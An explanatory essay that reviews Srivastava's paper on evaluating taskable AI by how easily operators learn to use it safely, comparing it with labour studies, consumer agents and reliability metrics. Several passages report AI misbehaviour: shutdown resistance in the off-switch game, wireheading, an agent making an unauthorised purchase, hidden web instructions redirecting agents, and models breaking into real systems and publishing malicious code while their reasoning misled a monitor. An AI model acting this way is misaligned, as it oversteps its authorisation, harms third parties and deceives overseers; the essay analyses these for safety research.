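# Siddharth Srivastava's "Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI"

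## What problem was the paper written to solve?

Siddharth Srivastava's *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI* (2021) is a five-page paper on how to evaluate AI systems that take instructions from people. Srivastava, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that researchers should judge such a system by how easily its intended users can learn to use it safely. Srivastava thinks this single standard would address both AI safety and the worry that AI will leave some workers behind.

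The paper appeared in the Blue Sky section of the *Proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (volume 35, pages 15064 to 15068). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2021), held the conference online from 2 to 9 February. AAAI describes the Blue Sky track as one where established researchers give a broad talk on a body of research or a promising new topic. Srivastava's talk was one of five that year. The Computing Community Consortium, a US research body that sponsored the previous year's edition, asked for ideas and visions that might lead researchers to new problems, applications or methods. It helps to read the paper with that brief in mind, because it offers two principles and five dimensions of evaluation but no formula, score or experiment. Srivastava leaves it to the research community to turn the dimensions into measurements.

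### Machines that are unsure what their users want

Srivastava uses "AI safety" to mean research on designing systems that people can safely instruct and control. His examples include two papers by the same four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Both papers start from the fact that people state their goals badly. For example, if a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for cleaning up dirt, the robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

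Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore drop the assumption that the machine starts out knowing its goal. They describe a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot has to work that out from what the human does. Older methods treated the human as an expert for the robot to watch, but this is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently, ignoring the onlooker, never shows where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate. Because the human and the robot share a reward in the game, the human has a reason to explain such things and the robot has a reason to ask. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls these games by their later name, "assistance games", and lists open problems, such as how a machine should interpret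 the behaviour of people who make mistakes, and how it should decide what to do when its actions affect several people with different interests.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal while it is off. The paper gives a robot three options: act at once, announce the action and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. Suppose the robot puts a 60% chance on the action being worth 10 units to the human and a 40% chance on its doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 units on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows which case is real will allow the action only if it is good, which raises the average to 6. So a robot that cares only about the human's interests, but is unsure what they are, does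 better by letting the human switch it off.

The result depends on the human being a good judge. If the human in that example decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1 unit, and the robot would do better to go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also warn against making a machine as uncertain as possible, since a machine with too little confidence in its own judgements is useless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch working.

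Srivastava is mostly concerned with what a person has to learn about the machine before giving it instructions, whereas in both Berkeley papers the person teaches the machine.

### How many jobs were at risk?

The labour research that Srivastava cites grew out of a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of US employees worked in jobs that computers could do within 10 to 20 years. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, thought this much too high because it treated whole occupations as automatable. Most occupations combine different tasks, and people with the same job title often do different work. Using survey data on the tasks that individual workers reported, they estimated that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 OECD countries, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria, with the United States also at 9%.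 They did not expect mass unemployment, but they expected workers with few qualifications to bear most of the burden of adjusting, and they called for retraining.

Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018) extended this kind of estimate to 32 countries, with a finer classification of occupations. According to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018), they found that about 14% of jobs, held by more than 66 million workers, had a probability of automation above 70%. Another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%, and the tasks and skill requirements of these jobs would probably change.

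Both estimates are now out of date. They rely on judgements that experts made in 2013 about what machines would soon be able to do, and a later OECD study, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, found that advances in AI and robotics had since made several high-level cognitive skills automatable. OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compared the 14% estimate with what happened between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by 12% on average, so the mass unemployment that some had feared did not arrive. But it grew by only 6% in the riskier half of occupations, against 18% in the safer half, and 74% of workers with little education were already in the riskier half at the start of the period. The estimates therefore did rather well over those years at forecasting which occupations would lag, but they are much less informative about how many people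 would lose their jobs.

### The question that Srivastava finds in both fields

Srivastava sees research on AI safety and research on the future of work as both asking how humans would work with AI systems. Safety researchers try to build systems that people can instruct and control, while research on the future of work, as Srivastava reads it, deals with the people who may be unable to do so.

This is a selective reading of the labour studies. Arntz and colleagues counted jobs whose tasks a machine could take over, and a person can lose such a job without ever having to operate the machine. The reading fits better with the 32% of jobs that Nedelkoska and Quintini expected to change, where the worker stays and has to cope with new technology. Whether one principle can serve both fields depends a good deal on which group of workers one means.

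Srivastava had connections to both. According to Arizona State University's *Siddharth Srivastava*, Srivastava researches AI, robotics and the theory of computation, and works on assistive robots that are safe and easy to interact with. The same page mentions a $1 million grant from the US National Science Foundation for research on robots that would help factory workers keep their jobs as more tasks become automated. Much of Srivastava's technical work is on planning, the branch of AI in which a machine works out a sequence of actions before acting. In the paper's acknowledgements, Srivastava thanks members of the university's Future of Work project, its Autonomous Agents and Intelligent Robots Lab, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley for discussions. CHAI had supported the work on the off-switch game. CHAI (2021) listed the paper among that year's AAAI publications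 by its faculty and affiliates, along with a paper by Pulkit Verma, Shashank Rao Marpally and Srivastava on learning what an AI system can do by asking it questions.

### Why principles and not a new design

Srivastava offers "declarative" principles and explicitly declines to propose a better robot. A declarative principle states what a system must achieve and leaves its builders free to choose how.

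The argument rests on a contrast between two ways to build an assistant. One is complex software that profiles its users and offers help to match. The other treats assistance as planning under uncertainty. The user's exact wants are uncertain, so the machine tracks the possibilities and chooses actions partly for what they will reveal about those wants.

If both were digital assistants for planning holidays, the profile builder might find from records of past trips that the user likes beaches, and suggest one. The planner would start with a range of goals the user might have, and ask whether an overnight flight is acceptable if the answer could change the plan enough to be worth the interruption. The profile builder's designers need data about past behaviour, while the planner's designers need a model of possible goals and how the user's answers relate to them. They would probably also report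 different results, such as the accuracy of predicted choices for the profile builder and the expected quality of the plan for the planner. Neither result would show which assistant is safer for someone who has never used one.

The planner in this contrast is closely related to the Berkeley work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best joint strategy for human and robot in their cooperative game reduces to a planning problem in which the hidden information is what the human wants. So the approach that many safety researchers favoured is, for Srivastava's purposes, one of the designs that a common standard would have to compare.

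Srivastava expects several benefits from such a standard. Researchers could track progress without looking inside each system, and the strengths and weaknesses of rival designs would be clearer. Buyers could tell whether a system suited them. Developers could see where their own applications needed more research.

The principles are general enough that two laboratories could agree a system should be easy to use safely and still measure "easy" in unrelated ways. They make systems comparable only once someone has settled on measurements, and the paper does not settle on any.

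### What counts as using a system, and who counts as its operator

The proposal is about *taskable* AI systems, which Srivastava defines as systems that carry out high-level tasks for a user over many steps, using any form of reasoning and planning. Examples include a household robot that can set the table or do the laundry, a factory robot that helps workers assemble heavy components, and a digital assistant that plans a holiday. The definition leaves open how the system works inside, as it must for the principles to apply to every design.

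Here, *using* such a system means only instructing it to change its behaviour as one wishes, whether by programming, text, speech or gesture. *Safety* is broader and covers all of the system's interactions with its surroundings, physical or online. A person who works next to a factory robot but never instructs it therefore matters to whether the robot is safe, but not to whether it is easy to use.

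*Operators* are the people who use the system in that narrow sense. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car. If the car accepts instructions from all its passengers, they are all operators. If it accepts them only from a qualified group, such as adults who have passed an exam in assisted driving, the exam defines the class of operators. Whoever decides who may instruct the car therefore decides who its operators are, and a claim that the car is easy to operate safely means little until we know who they are.

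In the off-switch game's toddler example, the robot itself had to weigh how far to trust the human's judgement. Srivastava also mentions a self-driving car that must decide whether to obey a child, but takes the example as a sign that the field needs better methods for working out which instructions each group of operators may give. This moves part of the problem from the machine's reasoning to the rules for its deployment, and people other than its designers can inspect those rules.

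Srivastava uses *Level 0* for systems that their designers optimise for performance alone. The performance measures are familiar from AI research and include how much computation and training data the system needs, how quickly it finishes a task and what resources it uses. They also include the risk of unsafe outcomes, so a Level 0 system need not be dangerous. It could have an excellent safety record even if only its own engineers knew how to instruct it, because none of these measures depends on who the operator is. Level I adds the requirement that operators find the system easy to use safely, and Level II adds that they find it easy to learn how to do so.

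## What do its principles and five dimensions ask of an AI system?

P1, the principle that defines Level I, reads: "An AI system must make it easy for its operators to use it safely." Srivastava presents it as common sense, then uses its wording to derive four dimensions for evaluating a system, labelled E1 to E4.

E1 comes from the word "operators" and covers how inclusive that group is. A system that only people with a PhD in AI can instruct does badly on E1, at least if its maker wants wide use. E2 covers how easily operators can change what the system does, E3 which tasks they can use it for, and E4 what form of safety guarantee the system provides. Srivastava considers a system better if its maker can state conditions under which the expected risk stays below some limit than if its maker can offer no limit. For instance, a delivery robot's maker might promise fewer than one injury per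 million trips as long as the robot stays on pavements and below walking speed.

### Buying safety by restricting use

These dimensions trade off against each other. Safety guarantees are often stronger when fewer people can operate the system, because its maker can promise more if every operator must first complete long training.

Robot vacuum cleaners are Srivastava's example of a machine with almost no entry requirements. They do a few well-defined things and cannot do much damage. People accept that a vacuum cleaner may pull on an electrical cable left on the floor, or that auto-completion software may send an email to the wrong person, because the expected damage is low. Industrial robots are at the other extreme. They typically work in areas that people cannot enter while the robots are active, except to guide them by hand within limits on speed and range. Only skilled engineers change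 what the robots do. The day-to-day operators watch them make predictable movements and can stop them from a designated safe area.

So today's systems satisfy P1 to some degree, but often because their makers have picked the users and narrowed the tasks. Srivastava accepts this as normal practice and mainly objects that the choice of operators tends to be implicit. He proposes specifying safety guarantees for each class of operators. A factory robot might come with one guarantee for the engineers who reprogram it and another for the workers who only start and stop it.

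Narrowing the range of tasks is less useful for assessing the safety of taskable AI. A conventional machine has a clearly limited set of uses, which makes its safety easier to classify. Users expect a taskable system to adapt to new surroundings and take on new goals, so safety tests on its current tasks may reveal little about its safety on later ones.

### The insufficiently trained operator

P1 also has what Srivastava calls a blind spot. It protects only operators, the people who already qualify to use the system, but leaves out how much training a person needs to qualify. Suppose a warehouse robot crushes a pallet of goods after a worker gives it an ambiguous instruction. After this or any other accident, the maker can reply that the worker had too little training to count as an operator, so the robot still complies with P1.

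E1 partly closes this loophole, though Srivastava does not discuss this. Each time the maker excludes a user, the set of real operators shrinks and the system looks less inclusive. But E1 covers only current operators, so it cannot distinguish a system that outsiders could master in an afternoon from one that would take them three years.

Srivastava also complains that a system can comply with P1 without being easy to understand. If P1 were enough, there would be no need for explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' behaviour intelligible to people. This seems a little too strong, because people who misunderstand a machine will often misuse it, so P1 gives its maker at least an indirect reason to explain it. Still, a maker could also satisfy P1 by drilling a few operators in a procedure that none of them understands.

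### What changes when operators have to learn

P2, which defines Level II, requires a system to make it easy for its operators "to learn how to use it safely". P2 keeps E1 to E4 and adds E5, which covers how easy the system is to learn, the prerequisites and training costs operators should expect, and whether they can train on the job.

P2 also redefines the operators as the people qualified to *start learning* how to use the system. In the self-driving car example, P1 applies to adults who have passed the exam, while P2 applies to everyone allowed to start preparing for it.

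A maker who blames an accident on poor training therefore admits a weakness on E5. If the maker instead claims that the person was unfit even to start learning, an evaluator can check whether the maker stated the prerequisites before the accident, since E5 covers those too.

Srivastava wants the deployed system to be responsible for training its users, and thinks AI is well suited to this because researchers already work on estimating users' skills and on tutoring software that finds gaps in them. The paper only sketches the idea, but a factory robot might apply it as follows. The robot has a list of the skills that a new kind of instruction requires, say loading parts, setting a speed limit and marking an area as off limits. It estimates from a worker's past use that the worker can already load parts, so it teaches only the other two skills. It accepts the new kind of instruction once the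 worker has shown both. Srivastava calls this "minimal differential training", which means teaching only the difference between what the task needs and what the person knows.

If the robot underestimates what the worker knows, it wastes an hour on a needless lesson. If it wrongly assumes the worker knows how to mark an area as off limits, it skips the lesson that would have prevented an injury. A sensible design would therefore require more evidence before skipping a safety lesson than before skipping any other.

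The same method would let a system offer different functions to different people. Srivastava distinguishes operators who use a manufacturing robot for predetermined tasks, those who give it new instructions, and those who are ready to learn how. A worker could move between these groups while doing the job.

Srivastava considers P1 sufficient without P2 for systems whose operators need hardly any qualifications, such as robot vacuum cleaners, and for systems that do not adapt and need only a few operators. P2 is for taskable systems meant to help large numbers of non-experts with many kinds of task.

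### A vacuum cleaner, an industrial robot and a consumer agent

The two machines from the paper still make a useful comparison, although the industrial robot standard that Srivastava cites has partly moved into a newer one. The cited document, ISO/TS 15066:2016, is a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, a safety standard for industrial robots, includes safety requirements for these collaborative applications. The Robot Report identifies those requirements as the former content of ISO/TS 15066. ISO still describes the 2016 document as complementary to the second part of the new standard, and ANSI's *Collaborative Industrial Robotic Package* includes it alongside both 2025 parts.

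OpenAI's Dots, which the company launched in September 2026, are an example of the kind of system P2 is meant for. A dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations. It can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts its user connects, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as "built to handle everything". Users can connect a dot to more than 4,000 apps and reach it through ChatGPT, text message, Slack, Teams or a voice call, according to the announcement's Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026). On personal plans, OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* limits dots to ChatGPT Plus or Pro subscribers aged 18 and over in supported regions. Users choose what the dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time.

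OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can set custom rules and that a separate check runs before a dot acts. Sending an email, deleting a file or making a purchase may require extra review, according to OpenAI's guidance on app permissions.

In the table, "judgement" marks an assessment that neither Srivastava nor OpenAI makes.

| Dimension | Robot vacuum cleaner | Industrial robot | OpenAI's Dots, December 2026 |
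|---|---|---|---|
| E1: who can operate it | People with almost no prior skills | Skilled engineers change its functions; trained workers monitor and stop it | Adult subscribers in supported regions. Judgement: a very broad group, chosen without regard to skill |
| E2: how easily they can change its behaviour | Judgement: easily, because there is little to change | Judgement: with difficulty, and deliberately so | By ordinary written or spoken instructions. Judgement: giving an instruction is easy, but foreseeing its effects is harder |
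| E3: which tasks it covers | A few well-defined ones | A closely controlled set | Open-ended work across the web and connected apps |
| E4: what safety guarantee it gives | Some hazards remain, but expected damage is low. Judgement: low stakes stand in for a guarantee | Restricted areas, limits on speed and range, monitoring. Judgement: the strongest of the three | Permissions, approvals and a check before acting. Judgement: these are safeguards and put no upper limit on expected harm |
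| E5: how easy it is to learn | Judgement: minutes, with no course needed | Specialised training. Judgement: costly for a newcomer | Guides and help pages. Judgement: quick to start, with an unknown cost of learning to use it safely |

Both the operators and the tasks of Dots vary widely, a combination that the industrial robot's rules prevent. Much of the safety of Dots therefore depends on permissions and approvals, which rely on the user knowing what to look for.

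For example, since 2 December 2026 a dot has been able to sign in to websites with saved logins once its user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) points out that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, so a user who expects to approve a single action has misunderstood the system. The article recommends checking four things before approving a login, including which websites the dot may open and what it remembers. It also reports OpenAI's statement that its protections reduce but do not remove the risk from hidden instructions, which an attacker can plant on a web page to redirect the agent. A user needs to know all of this to operate the dot safely, and E5 concerns how hard that knowledge is to acquire.

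OpenAI provides teaching material. The help index in *ChatGPT* lists a starter guide, answers to questions about when a dot needs approval, and general courses with assessments. For an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, OpenAI told users to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." This advice is useful, but a beginner could easily miss it, particularly when a newer agent is advertised as able to handle everything.

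OpenAI also emphasises that a dot learns how its user likes to work, whereas P2 is about the user learning what the dot will do. A dot that has learned someone's preferences may need fewer instructions, but its user could still have no idea how it will respond to a misleading web page.

OpenAI's release of Dots also created an implicit class of operators. At first a personal dot required the Pro plan, at $100 a month, and OpenAI told reporters that Pro users represented its "power user audience". OpenAI extended access to the $20 Plus plan in December. Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the initial release was limited because of the computing power dots need and to let OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. The high price may well have selected for experienced users, but it did not test anyone's ability to supervise an agent.

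### Are these dimensions metrics?

The five dimensions are questions, and most of them are not answered with a number, despite the word "metrics" in the paper's title. The answer to E3 is a set of tasks. An industrial robot can weld a car door but not vacuum a flat, while the reverse is true of a vacuum cleaner, so neither set contains the other, and the number of tasks in each depends on how finely one divides them. The answer to E4 is a form of guarantee. E5 combines ease, prerequisites, cost and place of training, and a system can do well on some of these but badly on others.

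Even if researchers agreed on a scale for each dimension, they would still need weights to combine the scores. Suppose system A scores 9 out of 10 for inclusiveness and 3 for safety, while system B scores 4 and 7. With equal weights, A wins, averaging 6 to B's 5.5. If safety counts double, B wins by 6 to 5. Without weights, one system can be ranked above another only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. No system in the table can be ranked above another this way, because the vacuum cleaner is the easiest to learn, the industrial robot has the strongest guarantee, and Dots cover the most tasks.

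Srivastava expects the missing measurements to come from research that combines AI with the study of human factors, with input from human-systems and industrial engineering, especially for E5. Until someone defines units for the dimensions, they work best as a checklist. Even then, a single ranking may not be desirable, since a hospital and a toy manufacturer have good reasons to weigh safety and inclusiveness differently.

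### Measuring the agent

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats a related problem much more exactly, proposing twelve measures of how dependably an AI agent behaves. The researchers, at Princeton University, thought average success rates hide too much. One of their examples is Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, which bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase.

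The measures fall under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and each runs from 0 to 1. For consistency of outcome, the evaluator runs the same task several times, finds the share of successes *p*, and computes (2*p* − 1)². With five runs, an agent that succeeds in all of them scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because a user knows what to expect from it. The final score is the average over all tasks.

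Robustness is the ratio of an agent's success rate under altered conditions to its success rate under normal ones. If an agent completes 80% of tasks as originally worded and 60% after someone rephrases them, it scores 60/80, or 0.75, for robustness to wording. Other tests inject faults into the agent's tools or change the format of its data.

Predictability depends on how well the agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the evaluator asks the agent for its confidence level and squares the difference between that level and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The score is 1 minus the average of these squares. An agent that is 90% confident on each of ten tasks scores 0.91 if it succeeds on nine and 0.59 if it succeeds on only five.

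Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the breaches. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They average the other three groups into an overall score but leave safety out. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks and otherwise behaves perfectly would score 0.99 for safety, and averaging would hide the problem further. They treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

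Unlike E1 to E5, this has units, a procedure and default weights. Rabanser and colleagues admit that the choice of measures is subjective and that other users may want different weights, but a critic can rerun the calculation with those weights. They applied the measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer service tasks, each run five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the period, even though accuracy rose. The newer models gave better confidence estimates and broke fewer rules, but they remained inconsistent between runs, and many were still sensitive to rewording. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.5, but dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, so these results do not establish how reliable a dot is.

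*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on their surroundings or retain memory, and dots do both. It also warns that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge, so scores alone do not settle which agent is better.

These measures are relevant to learning how to use an agent. If two phrasings of the same request produce different results, a beginner has to learn which one works. If the same request succeeds one day and fails the next, the beginner may learn the wrong lesson from either result. But no learners take part in the tests. Rabanser and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-4o, write the alternative phrasings, and took confidence ratings from the agents. An agent could therefore get full marks on all twelve measures even if people needed three months of study before they could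 instruct it.

### Measuring the learner

Usability engineers, who test how easily people can use a product, have measured learnability for decades. They commonly give first-time users a set of tasks and record how long those users take to reach a stated level of proficiency. They distinguish learnability from efficiency, which is how quickly people work once they know the product. Keyboard shortcuts, for example, are efficient for experts but hard for beginners to discover. E2 and E5 differ in much the same way, so the idea behind E5 is older than the paper might suggest.

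An ordinary learnability test usually defines proficiency by speed and errors, so it would need some changes to serve P2. For a consumer agent, a researcher might recruit 40 adults with no technical background and count the hours until each can complete 19 out of 20 tasks without an unwanted payment or a message to the wrong person. Some tasks would include a request that the user ought to refuse. The result would be the number of hours a known group needs to reach a known standard, which is the kind of answer E5 calls for. The researcher would have to repeat the test after any update that changed the agent's behaviour.

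Such a test could also easily miss rare harms. If the agent did something disastrous once in every 1,000 tasks, a single round of 800 tasks across all 40 people would have about a 45% chance of missing it. An agent could therefore do well on E5 while the limit on expected risk required by E4 remained unknown.

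## Does ease of learning unite AI safety with the future of work?

Srivastava claims that AI systems that are bad for safety and those that are bad for workers both do badly on E5, the dimension for how easy a system is to learn. The paper makes this argument in one short paragraph.

Srivastava names two safety faults. One is wireheading, in which a system earns its reward by tampering with the measurement of its success. For instance, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could cover its own camera. The other is deriving the wrong objective from an instruction. If a user asks for a clear floor before guests arrive, a robot might put the children's toys in the bin. Either fault makes it hard for operators to learn how specific an instruction must be to be safe, so the system does badly on E5. A system that takes months of training to use well also does badly on E5, and it shuts out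 workers who cannot spare that time. P2 includes E5 and P1 does not, so Srivastava concludes that P2 covers both fields.

The worry about workers had grown, Srivastava guesses, because people who were not AI experts had begun to use AI where mistakes could be dangerous, but only highly skilled people could safely debug or modify these supposedly assistive systems.

### How much of the safety work does E5 do?

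A robot that always throws the toys away is easy to learn, because its owner finds out on the first day and from then on asks it to put them in the toy box. Learning gets harder when the robot's misreadings vary, so that it throws away the toys today and a passport next month, and each correction fixes only one case. E5 is therefore better at detecting unpredictable errors than errors in general.

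Wireheading is worse for a learner because it corrupts the feedback. The robot with the covered camera reports a clean floor, and an owner who trusts the report concludes that the instruction worked. A researcher who tests learnability without checking the floor could even record that owner as a quick learner.

Other harmful systems are easy to learn. For example, a payment assistant might send money wherever its user tells it to, without asking for confirmation. Anyone could learn to use it in a minute, but one mistyped account number could cost them their savings. P2 still counts against this assistant, because it requires safe use and includes E4. But the same is true of P1, so P2 adds nothing here.

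Srivastava could reply that nobody has learned to use the assistant *safely* until they can reliably avoid such losses. Every unsafe system would then do badly on E5, and the unification would hold almost by definition. But evaluators would have to know what safe use is before they could score how easily people learn it. It seems more useful to read E5 narrowly, as a measure of how easily people learn to give good instructions, but then it covers only the harms that better instructions could prevent.

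### Would a better-taught operator have prevented the 2026 break-ins?

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. In each, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

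Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, so a more careful operator could have prevented them all. But Srivastava defines "using" a system narrowly, as instructing it, which includes writing prompts but not configuring the network. It is much less clear that better prompts would have been enough to prevent the incidents.

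Anthropic tested something close to this by restarting its models partway through the recorded runs and changing the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Clearer signs that these systems were real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

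Better instructions would therefore probably have helped a good deal with Opus 4.7 and much less with Mythos 5. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Changes to the models produced that improvement, though Anthropic is cautious about how far simulated results carry over to the real world. Isolation is not a complete solution either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

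All these models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Still, the incidents fit part of Srivastava's argument fairly well. Even specialist operators had not learned which instructions were safe, as one would expect with a system that does badly on E5.

The incidents fit less well with Srivastava's hope that systems which explain themselves will be easier to learn. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, the company had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied on it so heavily. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic tried on the transcript. An operator who learns from a system's explanations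 needs some independent way to check them.

### Operators who mean harm

Srivastava does not discuss people who learn to use an AI system to hurt others. If an agent takes an afternoon to master instead of a month, fraudsters save that time too. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) notes that tests of how people interact with a model can also reveal how easy it is to use for malicious ends. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including surveillance, influence operations, and scams and fraud.

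Srivastava's proposal to set different permissions for different classes of operators does not help much here, because it sorts people by skill, and a fraudster can pass an exam. A maker could extend its E4 guarantee to hostile operators, but it would need measures such as refusals, identity checks or monitoring, some of which would also hinder honest users.

However, keeping a system hard to learn is a poor defence against misuse, because it would deter a nurse with one free hour a week long before it deterred a criminal group that could train full time. The misuse objection is a reason to require more on E4 as a system gets easier to learn. Srivastava's framework allows this but gives no rule for how much more to require.

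### Helping novices and hiring fewer of them

If the work half of the argument is right, AI that is easy to learn will help the people most likely to be left behind. A study of customer support provides good evidence for this. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large business software company. The company gave them a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that followed their chats with customers and suggested replies. Members of the same team received it at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the economists could compare the change in each agent's results with the change among agents who did not yet have it.

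With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30%, while the most skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't use it.

All this took one three-hour online training session. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also found that agents kept some of their gains during software outages, when the suggestions stopped, so they had apparently learned something lasting about the job.

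This supports Srivastava, though less directly than it may seem. The agents accepted, edited or ignored an AI system's suggestions rather than setting it tasks, and they mostly learned how to do customer support. The study is therefore weaker evidence on whether beginners can learn to instruct a taskable system safely.

It also leaves open what happens to jobs. If demand stayed the same, a 15% gain would let 87 agents do the work of 100. A company might instead hire more novices, since they become useful sooner, or look for a system that replaces them altogether. The economists mention both possibilities but had no data on overall hiring.

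*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined employment using payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. It sorted occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths between November 2022 and June 2026, and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

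The three economists do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. In a slightly different sample, young workers' employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The difference fell to 9 points when the economists controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

If AI is responsible for even part of the gap, P2 misses something important, because the gap opened mainly when employers hired fewer young people, and the on-the-job training that E5 counts doesn't help people who are never hired. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to support their own work, although newer usage data make this second pattern less clear.

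Ease of learning does not distinguish AI that assists workers from AI that replaces them. For example, a firm with five bookkeepers might adopt an invoicing agent that is easy to learn and needs only one of them to supervise it. The agent would score highly on P2, but the other four bookkeepers would be out of work.

### Necessary for both, sufficient for neither

Srivastava writes that systems that are not beneficial, whether for safety or for the future of work, "fare poorly on P2". Taken literally, this means that any system that does well on P2 is beneficial in both respects, but the invoicing agent is a counterexample.

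It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that, for taskable systems meant for large numbers of non-experts, P2 is necessary in both fields but not sufficient in either. If such a system isn't easy to learn to use safely, many non-experts will give it dangerous instructions and others will never get to use it. The restriction to non-experts fits Srivastava's own exemption for non-adaptive systems with few operators. This more modest unification would still give safety researchers and labour researchers something they both have reason to measure.

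Web searches for the paper's title return catalogue entries but no substantial response from outside Srivastava's lab, although they could easily miss a discussion in a paper on another subject. The best outside comparisons are two papers that address similar questions without citing Srivastava.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) sets out separate necessary and sufficient conditions for an AI system to benefit someone. Roughly, the system must not push people below a basic minimum in areas such as health and bodily integrity, or set back the life plans they have chosen. To count as assistance, it must also improve their ability to pursue those plans. In one example, a relative buys a monitoring system to keep an older person safe, but the older person cares more about privacy. The relative might learn to operate it in minutes. P2 concerns the person giving the instructions,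 but here the burden falls on someone else, as it does with the four bookkeepers.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that nobody can judge an AI system's safety from its outputs alone, because harm depends on how people respond and what the system does next. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The reply "Take a bowl" sounds harmless, but the child may put a metal one in the microwave. A safe chatbot would specify a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

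They define safety by the worst case. Let *A* be the set of actions that the system's designers assume the person might take. A starting situation is safe if the AI has a strategy that never leads to failure, whichever actions in *A* the person takes. To enforce this, they propose a filter that checks each action before the AI takes it and allows it only if a cautious fallback strategy could still keep the person safe afterwards.

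One can use this definition to state what P2 adds, although neither paper does so. Training makes *A* smaller. An adult who knows about metal and microwaves will not put the wrong bowl in, so "take a bowl" is safe advice for the adult but not for the child. E5 measures how much training it takes to get a person from the child's *A* to the adult's. A system that is safe even with the child's *A* needs hardly any training, so it does well on E5.

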